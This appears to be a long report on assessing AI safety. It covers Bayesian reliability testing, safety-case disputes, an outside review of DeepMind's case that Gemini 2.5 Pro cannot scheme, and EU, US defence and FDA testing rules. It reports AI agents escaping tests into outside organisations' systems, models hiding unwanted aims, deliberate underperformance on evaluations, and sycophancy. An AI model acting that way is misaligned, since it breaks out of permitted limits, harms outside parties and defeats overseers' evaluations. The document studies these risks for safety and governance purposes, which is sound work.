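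Switching the brake off could make matters worse. Even if drivers without it fail to react in only 5% of dangerous encounters, they will hit 50 pedestrians in every 1,000 such encounters. Drivers who have learned to rely on the brake might do worse at first. The carmaker may therefore have good reason to keep the brake running during the repair, but it needs a new claim that the evidence supports, and a new decision from whoever approved the old claim.

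The carmaker could find this problem only because it had detailed records. Salako and Muhammad study a safety monitor that can intervene in a self-driving car's decisions (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). A simple log might count the monitor's failures without distinguishing unnecessary interventions from missed ones. They find that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

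Detailed records still require judgement. When a car brakes and nobody is hurt, the safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, as they did for the 400 drivers, so the 60% is an estimate. Salako and Muhammad assume such judgements are credible and do not model errors in them.

Few published cases plan for this kind of revision. In a review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues found that at most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring in use. Without that link, nobody has a clear reason to reopen a claim when field data contradict it. Kelly (2026) argues in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* that a case for a machine-learning component should reflect how confidence in it changes over time.

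### Using early evidence to reduce late testing

Early evidence can also reduce the amount of testing needed before release. The zero-failure bound described earlier leaves out what assessors already knew, so showing with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, however carefully engineers designed it.

Bayesian inference is one way to count the earlier evidence. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior, and when tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on which prior the assessor chose.

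Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) extended the method to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states a single probability, θ, that the failure rate is at most an ambitious target, ε. The method considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the least favourable one.

Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the failure rate is at most p, a less demanding limit than ε, and the tests produce no failures. In the least favourable prior, systems that meet the target only just meet it, so they are as likely as possible to fail a test. The remaining systems are only just worse than p, which makes them as hard as possible to catch. After n tests without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is at least:

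θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For example, suppose the target is one failure in 100,000 (ε = 0.00001), the claimed limit is one in 10,000 (p = 0.0001) and the prior confidence is 90% (θ = 0.9). Out of 1,000 systems, 900 would then meet the target and 100 would be just worse than the limit. After 8,300 tests each, about 828 of the 900 and 44 of the 100 would have had no failures. A system with no failures therefore has a 95% chance of meeting the target.

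The assessor needs about 32,700 clean tests with a prior confidence of 50%, and about 57,100 with a prior confidence of 10%. In this example, the method requires fewer tests than the zero-failure bound only when prior confidence is above roughly 56%, and it requires more below that.

The word "confidence" also means something different in each method. In the zero-failure bound, it is based on the chance that a system over the limit would pass every test. In the Bayesian method, it is the probability that this system is within the limit, given the prior and the results.

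In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's standard of 275 million miles without a death. If assessors are already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles are enough, which would take Kalra and Paddock's fleet about three years instead of 12.5. If they are only 10% confident, they need 476 million miles.

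The method cannot support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the target ε, however many tests the system passes, because the prior contains no information about how far below ε the rate might be.

A single failure can also remove the benefit. After a failure, the calculation needs a lowest possible failure rate, which engineers might base on unavoidable hardware faults. If they choose one in ten million and one of the 8,300 tests fails, the guaranteed confidence falls from 95% to about 2%. Under the least favourable prior, the good systems are now almost perfect, so a failure strongly suggests that this system is not one of them. Regaining 95% confidence would take about 76,600 tests in total with no further failures, compared with about 47,400 under the standard bound that allows one failure.

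These figures apply to a system that does not change and works in stable conditions. Zhao and colleagues adapt the calculation for cars that receive a major update or move to a new environment, but the assessor must then justify a belief about how the old and new failure rates relate. Salako and Muhammad also describe work by Bishop and colleagues that links the calculation to staged release. A short period of safe driving supports a limited next stage, and the evidence from that stage supports a larger one.

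### Where prior confidence can come from

Any saving depends on θ, so θ needs its own justification. Suppose a company claims a θ of 90% and stops after 8,300 clean tests. A reviewer who thinks 50% was more reasonable would be only 68% confident in the result. A company that starts with 95% confidence needs no late tests. Assessors should therefore fix θ before the late tests begin and not count the same test results towards both θ and n.

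Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ partly on safety subsystems, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop. These can be simple enough to build without machine learning, so engineers can verify them by established methods. For the database agent, the equivalent is the software that holds every deletion for 48 hours. Engineers can inspect that code far more thoroughly than they can the language model, and may reasonably be 90% confident that the code fails less than once in 100,000 deletions.

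Engineers can also base θ on the record of similar systems that were checked in the same way. If 18 of 20 earlier products turned out to be as reliable as hoped, the estimate of θ is 90%, but with so few products the 95% lower limit is only about 72%. Using 72% raises the number of clean tests needed from 8,300 to about 22,200. The engineers also need enough field data on each earlier product to know that it met the target.

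This argument is weaker for a new frontier model, which may have abilities that its predecessors lacked. Models from one developer may also share training data and methods, so ten earlier models with good records do not provide ten independent pieces of evidence. *CUBICS* (2026) lists subjective priors and correlated or unrepresentative evidence as general weaknesses of Bayesian approaches.

Simulated tests can raise θ if the simulation resembles real use, but SMIRK's sparse simulated roads did not. Component results can also show that a high θ is unreasonable. With its guard, SMIRK's component missed about 3% of nearby pedestrians, thousands of times more than one in 100,000. A carmaker would need another safeguard to justify such an ambitious target.

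It is also unsafe to base θ on a fall in how often human drivers take over from a self-driving car. The software may have improved, but drivers may also have begun to trust it too much and stopped stepping in when they should. Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety claims on this trend alone.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method and notes that high prior confidence could reduce testing to a feasible level. This is most plausible for a narrow system with a simple, separate safeguard. For a general-purpose model without one, assessors will rarely be able to justify a θ high enough to reduce testing much.

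### When developers cannot list the hazards in advance

The case for the brake starts with a list of hazards, but developers of a general-purpose model often find the most important hazards only by testing it. For this situation, Lee and colleagues propose a "discovery-driven" pattern that makes the search for hazards part of the argument.

The main claim is conditional: the system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated context and under stated controls. For the triage assistant, the task is advising on symptoms, the context is adults writing in English, and the main control is the rule that brings in a nurse. Three arguments support the claim, each with its own kind of reasoning:

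- The controls work. If the software blocks advice on home treatment until a nurse has read the conversation, the assistant cannot give that advice on its own. Engineers can establish this by inspecting and testing the rule.
- The developers understand the hazards they have found. The team traced the missed heart attacks to clinical wording in the training examples, and its two repairs address that cause.
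- The remaining risk is low enough. The failure rate of 0.6% in the final test is below the 2% that the requirement permits, even allowing for chance.

The developers also document how they will keep looking for hazards and which monitoring results would make them reopen the case. If nurses report that the assistant is missing strokes, they add the hazard to the case, explain it, repair the system and measure the remaining risk again. Each round adds to the case and keeps the parts that still hold.

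The second argument is the easiest to get wrong because an explanation can fit the evidence and still be mistaken. Lee and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, so the triage team should test rival explanations, such as the assistant struggling with long messages rather than everyday words. If the rival is correct, the repair may work on the test messages but fail elsewhere.

The pattern also depends on how well the developers search for hazards. A team that searches carelessly will find few hazards and can explain all of them, so its case may look tidier than a more careful team's. Reviewers need evidence of how well the team searched, such as the share of deliberately planted faults it found. Lee and colleagues have not shown how the pattern performs in practice. Their case study, of an AI system that scores bids for government contracts, uses a different pattern that compares the system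 with human reviewers.

### The dispute over frontier AI

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 after a fire at the Windscale reactor, and other industries followed after accidents of their own. Interest in using them for frontier AI has grown quickly since 2024. Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI safety cases have kept what made the earlier ones useful.

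Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that most frontier AI safety cases serve mainly to justify releasing a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no unacceptable behaviour and concludes that it is safe. They object that an aircraft is safe because engineers reduced its dangers throughout the design, and flight tests are only one step in showing this. A safety case should therefore start before development and continue until the system goes out of use.

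One of the papers they criticize is *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, published in 2024 by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. It focuses on whether developers should deploy a system for a particular period, although it says they could adapt the approach to decisions about further training. Buhl and colleagues also use deployment as their main example. They suggest arguing that current models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, and that for more capable models, developers could argue that safeguards are effective or that the system will not use its dangerous abilities.

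The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues. They say that a case can inform a decision to begin training, and that in some fields developers write one before they build the system and update it throughout its life. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a later article by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK AI Security Institute, describes engineers consulting an evolving case when they decide whether to train a model to refuse certain requests. An incident team could consult the same case after someone publishes a way around the safeguards. The disagreement is largely about emphasis, but Feakins and colleagues are right that the early stages have received less detailed work.

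Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative for two dangers: a model that hides unwanted aims, and one that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each, they list controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. In the weapons case, they start from the fact that developers cannot completely remove relevant information from the training data. Developers therefore train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add further safeguards and record the remaining risk. A named person then decides whether to accept that risk. That person must also consider side effects, such as the increase in sycophancy that training on human preferences can cause. The sketch shows where evidence would go, but not that the available evidence would be strong enough.

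Development evidence deserves more weight when it better predicts how the finished system will behave. Aircraft engineers can often calculate how a thicker part will affect strength, but AI developers usually cannot calculate how a change to the training data will affect a model. This is a good reason for frontier AI cases to rely more on tests of the finished system than an aircraft case would.

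But development records can change what a test result means. For example, a training error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's written reasoning to the reward software. An assessor who saw only the release tests might take reassuring reasoning as good evidence of the model's intentions, while one who knew about the error would give it less weight. Even if developers cannot calculate the effect of each training decision, the case should include the decisions and mistakes that affect how to interpret the tests.

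In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) suggest a safety case that combines the two approaches. One part covers the general-purpose model and its dangerous abilities, and another covers the complete system in its actual setting. A third uses AMLAS for models trained for one purpose, and a fourth weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness. The triage company could use the model developer's evidence in the first part, but it would still have to show that patients are safe with its own instructions, software and nurses.

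Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). People who have to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for evidence that it is dangerous. The problem is worse if the company is unlikely to stop when the argument fails, as Greenblatt expects. Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that set out the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and the views of employees. Outside experts without a financial interest would review the reports and any material the company had removed.

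Greenblatt also considers the main reply, that developers should bear the burden of proof. Evidence about advanced AI may be sparse, and companies may benefit from not looking for bad news if the public standard is whether anyone has proved a serious risk. Requiring companies to demonstrate safety would make ignorance count against them. Greenblatt agrees that the burden belongs with developers, but predicts that they will respond with poor safety cases and that exposing these will rarely lead to strong action. As a compromise, a risk report could include both a safety case and criticism of it.

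Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's complaint applies to the frontier AI version rather than to safety cases in general. This answers the concern about one-sided evidence better than the concern about incentives, which also arises in older industries. An official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan criticised safety cases that had become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that organisations adopt safety cases because the approach seems sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

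A developer can reduce the problem by having someone else try to refute the case, and by deciding in advance what to do if they succeed. Neither step helps if managers intend to release the model regardless. Buhl and colleagues also concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system. For now, a developer writing an honest case may have to conclude that it cannot show the system is safe enough.

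### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing unwanted goals). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports what six outside reviewers found in such an attack on this case. Each reviewer worked about one day a week for three months, for a total of roughly four person-months.

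The reviewers used Assurance 2.0. To counter the developer's natural bias, they set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They first read the case separately and noted their concerns, so that they would not adopt one another's views. Later they checked each step of the argument, looked for ways the system could cause harm and wrote three opposing cases.

They praised DeepMind for making a clear claim, explaining its argument and publishing its tests. They also found that basic information was missing:

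- Purpose. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.
- System. The case did not make clear whether it covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and safeguards.
- Setting. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- Harm. It did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included any incident costing more than $1 billion.
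- Duration. It did not explain which changes in the model's behaviour would make it invalid, even though DeepMind was working to improve some of the same abilities that the case said the model lacked.

The reviewers also had no hazard analysis, risk estimates or safety requirements derived from them. DeepMind may have had these documents, but it did not publish them with the case. Without them, the reviewers could not check whether the tests covered the most important dangers.

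One step in the argument was weak. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at concealment, and that the same would be true of an AI system. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

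Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but the CrowdStrike outage was well above it, costing an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both were accidents, whereas DeepMind's case concerned deliberate harm. The CrowdStrike example still undermines the general claim about oversight, because a single approved change did that much damage without any concealment.

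The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model did poorly on these particular tests, but only weak support for the claim DeepMind needed, which was that the model would lack the tested abilities in use. They also argued that tests of a finished model cannot justify a high-stakes deployment without evidence about how the organisation develops and oversees the model. Feakins and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of safety engineering.

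These criticisms apply most strongly if DeepMind relied on the case for a real decision. The reviewers judged it by that standard, which may be too strict for a research paper. Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped create Assurance 2.0, so the finding that the method worked well needs confirmation from people with no stake in it. The claim that definitions are missing is easier to verify, since anyone can check the published case.

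The reviewers contacted DeepMind only to clarify the main claim before the project and to invite comments on a draft near the end. They therefore spent much of their time reconstructing the system, its setting and its hazards. With closer contact, they could have returned the case early and requested the missing material. They recommend that a developer who has to keep evidence secret disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

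Four person-months is a long review for a company under pressure to release a model, and the reviewers leave open whether a faster one would work. Starting earlier would help, because the system definition, intended setting and hazard analysis belong in a preliminary case. Reviewers could examine these while the developer is still training the model, then spend the weeks before release on the final test results.

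## What laws and official procedures require at each stage

DeepMind could decide when to write its safety case and how much to show outsiders, but other developers must follow a law or an official procedure that sets what they assess and by when. EU rules mainly distinguish between the periods before and after a product reaches the market. In US defence, early and late tests differ mainly in who runs them and who uses the system. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) separates tests of a design that is still changing from tests of the final one.

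### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models and reduce the risks, but contains no timetable for testing.

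*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, supplies one. The European Commission appointed them as independent experts to lead the drafting, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text online. The Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. According to Tech Policy Press, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not.

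Measure 1.2 of the Code describes two levels of assessment. In the first, developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, which can be fully automated. They choose and justify the trigger points for these evaluations in advance, for example a date, a certain amount of computing used in training, or when more people get access.

The second level is a full risk assessment, which developers must complete, at a minimum, before they place the model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and begin again.

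The quality rules in Appendix 3 bind only the evaluations in the full assessment:

| Subject | Rule for the full assessment |
|---|---|
| Rigour | The results must be sound, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the test |
| Hidden abilities | Evaluators must draw out what the model can do at least as well as a likely attacker could, and reduce the chance that it deliberately underperforms |
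| Safeguards | Evaluators must test them under attack, and more thoroughly the more the decision depends on them |
| Resources | Qualified staff need enough access, computing and time. For most risks and methods, at least 20 working days is appropriate |
| Independence | Outside evaluators must take part, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable |

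The exemption for lighter evaluations allows quick checks. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could not have met a standard of 20 working days. But a weak early test may underestimate a model's abilities, and the developer may then see no reason to test it more thoroughly.

An early result can lead to a full assessment before release. Under Measure 1.2, developers must use the results of the lighter evaluations, along with monitoring and incident reports, to decide whether to widen the assessment or carry out the full process. The Code doesn't specify a score that makes this compulsory, but developers must define measurable levels of capability for the main risks. Under Measure 4.2, they may continue development only if the risks are acceptable.

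An automated test halfway through training might show that a model can break into a simulated company network that its predecessor failed to breach. If the developer can foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model before continuing.

The two levels only partly match the distinction between exploration and confirmation. Full assessments must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, while a lighter evaluation may consist of a fixed set of questions. A developer that did only the minimum could therefore leave any serious search for unknown hazards until just before release, when they are expensive to fix.

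### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and border control, and AI built into certain regulated products. Article 9 requires developers to test these systems to find the most suitable measures against risks, and to make sure the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose and meet the Act's requirements.

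They must test the system whenever appropriate during development, and always before it goes on the market or into service. They must set the metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand, but the Act does not supply the numbers. The triage assistant's release plan, with its 1% limit on missed emergencies, would fit this rule. A company with a 5% limit could also claim to have set its threshold in advance, so a regulator would still have to judge whether that threshold suited an emergency service.

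Article 9 also permits testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 adds protections for many of these tests, including informed consent and a six-month limit that developers can extend once.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed them. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cybersecurity360's *EU AI Act*, nine days before that deadline. Il Patto Sociale's *Semplificate le norme europee sull’intelligenza artificiale, Bruxelles vuole favorire l’innovazione* gives the new dates:

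- 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as education, employment, critical infrastructure and border control
- 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as lifts and toys.

Annex III of the Act lists emergency triage of patients among the sensitive uses, so the earlier date would probably apply to the triage assistant.

### Developmental and operational testing in US defence

The US Department of Defense has separate documents for early and late tests of AI. Its guidebook *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) advises people who develop and buy AI-enabled systems. DoD Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The table compares the usual form of each kind of test.

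| | Developmental testing | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find faults, check the system against its specification and see whether it is ready for operational tests | Determine whether military units can carry out their missions with the system and keep it working |
| Tester | The programme office, with government engineers and the contractor | A separate test organisation within the armed service. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees major programmes |
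| Users | Mostly engineers and specialist test staff | Typical military users |
| Setting | Laboratories, simulators and test ranges | The field, in conditions as close to combat as practical |
| Decision | What to fix, and whether to move to the next stage | Whether the system is ready for full production and use |

Section 4171 of Title 10 of the US Code requires a late assessment of major weapons programmes. A programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must also report to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the system is effective and suitable for combat.

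The same law generally bars the contractor's employees from taking part in this testing unless they would do the same job when the system is used in combat. This exception could matter for AI if the contractor's engineers will adjust a model in the field. A test without them would be unrealistic, but their presence could hide how badly the system works when they are absent.

Retraining creates another difficulty. Suppose a drone that recognises vehicles passes its operational test in a desert, and the contractor then retrains it for snow. New developmental tests can measure how often it recognises a snow-covered truck, but they may not show whether soldiers who learned to trust it in the desert will notice its new mistakes.

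The late stage also depends on having enough people to oversee it. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director's office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. In his memo, Hegseth cited duplicated work and functions that the law did not require. The office kept its legal duties but had fewer staff to review test plans and check whether a service's favourable conclusion followed from its results.

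### Usability testing of medical devices

In *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA distinguishes formative evaluation from final validation, which engineers often call summative testing, using Scriven's term. In formative evaluations, a manufacturer watches people use sketches, prototypes or early versions and changes whatever confuses them. The manufacturer can use a few participants and change the design between sessions.

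The final test is stricter. Participants must represent the intended users and perform every critical task, meaning any task where a mistake could cause serious harm. They use the final design in realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, which for the triage company means at least 15 patients and 15 nurses.

Such a test is good at finding common problems. If a confusing screen misleads one patient in ten, a formative test with five patients has a 41% chance of revealing it, and a final test with 15 has a 79% chance. But if all 15 use the assistant correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is still 18%. The FDA therefore expects the manufacturer to investigate the cause of each serious error and decide whether a design change could reduce the risk, rather than treat the result as a failure rate with a pass mark.

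In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA further advises manufacturers to test the model on data independent of the development data, and to assess how people use its output where this affects performance. It also advises them to check that users can find and understand important information, such as the device's limitations. For the triage assistant, that means checking whether patients take "seek urgent care" to mean within an hour or within a week. Manufacturers cannot learn this from the model's score alone, as Bean and colleagues' results showed.

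### Models in use before release

A company can use a powerful model internally before the model reaches any of the EU's market deadlines. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The incidents with early versions of Mythos Preview also happened during internal use, before its release.

Under the Code, giving staff access to a model is an obvious trigger point for a lighter evaluation. The full assessment may not be due until the model is placed on the market, but the developer must later describe how it has used the model in its report to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

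Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act itself covers internal use. The argument that it does starts from Article 2(1), which covers systems that a company puts into service, a term the Act defines to include the company's own use. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent seems to fit this description. Excluding such agents would also be odd, because the Act could then cover a simple internal tool but not the company's most capable model.

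The main counterarguments rely on exemptions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

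Pistillo concludes that Articles 2(6) and 2(8) hardly support excluding all internal use. A small model that researchers train to study hidden faults is clearly a scientific instrument, unlike an agent that writes code for the company's next product. Other cases are harder to classify because the same research may produce both general knowledge and a better product.

California's Senate Bill 53 addresses this gap more directly. It requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, so they cannot wait until public release to begin.

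### The dispute over the research exemption

The exemption for testing became a practical issue in October 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. The AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

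Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays opposing arguments from Euronews about whether the EU AI Act covers escaped models. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act clearly does not apply to development and testing, and called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

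Scannell has the better argument about the escape itself, because companies place products on the market by supplying them, and a company whose agent breaks out of a test has not supplied anything. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its exemption, but an accident hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which describes a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose.

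The Commission may have a stronger argument than treating an escape as a release. The exemption covers only work done before a model goes on the market or into service, so it offers less protection if the company was already selling the model or using it internally during the test. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις* relays a similar view from Bloomberg's sources, who say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a model was never released or used outside testing, the companies can still reply that the duties had not begun.

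In early December, the Commission said it had only requested information and was assessing the answers. Newsit reported that formal investigations could begin that month or in January.

Even if the official's interpretation prevails, the rule would take effect only after a model escapes. That gives companies a reason to prevent escapes, but it does not require anyone to check the isolation before a test starts. It would also treat companies that took the same risk differently. If two companies carelessly left the same internet connection open during a test, and only one company's model reached a business that operates in the EU, the Act would apply only to the company whose model reached that business.

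### What fixed stages gain and lose

Requiring an assessment at a fixed stage makes it easier to hold someone responsible. A regulator can ask for a report due by a certain date, see who approved the release and compare the results with thresholds set earlier. If a company promises only to assess its model continuously, outsiders may struggle to show that it missed anything. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that the AI Office has had powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. The Next Web quotes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, as saying that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation.

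The weakness is that the approved model may soon be out of date. If a company changes its model every two weeks and a full evaluation takes four weeks, the evaluators will always be testing an old version.

Measure 7.6 of the Code partly addresses this. When a developer deliberately changes a model enough to undermine its safety justification, it must complete a new full assessment before releasing the change. Further training, new tools and more computing per answer can all be changes of this kind. For its most capable models, the developer must normally update its report at least every six months. It can keep the parts of the old assessment that still apply, much as in the change impact analysis for the triage assistant.

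Whether a change gets a full assessment depends largely on whether the developer judges it large enough. As with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, several changes that each look harmless could add up to a large one without any of them prompting a full assessment. Developers can reduce this risk by comparing each new version with both its immediate predecessor and the last version that was fully assessed.

High-risk systems raise a similar problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the wording of Article 17 arguably supports treating the Act's data duties as static requirements to meet before release. Static requirements are a poor fit for an agent that keeps collecting data in use. The Act is more flexible about changes to a system that continues to learn. Under Article 43, if the developer specified and assessed such changes in advance, they do not require a new conformity assessment, the formal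 check that a system meets the Act's requirements.

The FDA has a more developed version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they could create. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time.

The triage company could use such a plan to add everyday descriptions of symptoms every three months, provided each version passed a new held-out test. Letting the assistant recommend doses would fall outside the plan and need a separate review. Such plans work well for a narrow device, because its developers can predict most useful changes. They are harder to apply to a frontier model, since retraining may produce abilities the plan doesn't cover.

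Frontier developers could instead link more demanding checks to events such as first use by staff, access to the internet or permission to act without approval. The Code already allows such trigger points, but the evaluations at those points do not have to meet any of the standards in Appendix 3. Applying a few of these standards earlier, such as those on hidden abilities and safeguards, would take less work than a full assessment and cover the period when a company's own staff may be the first people at risk.
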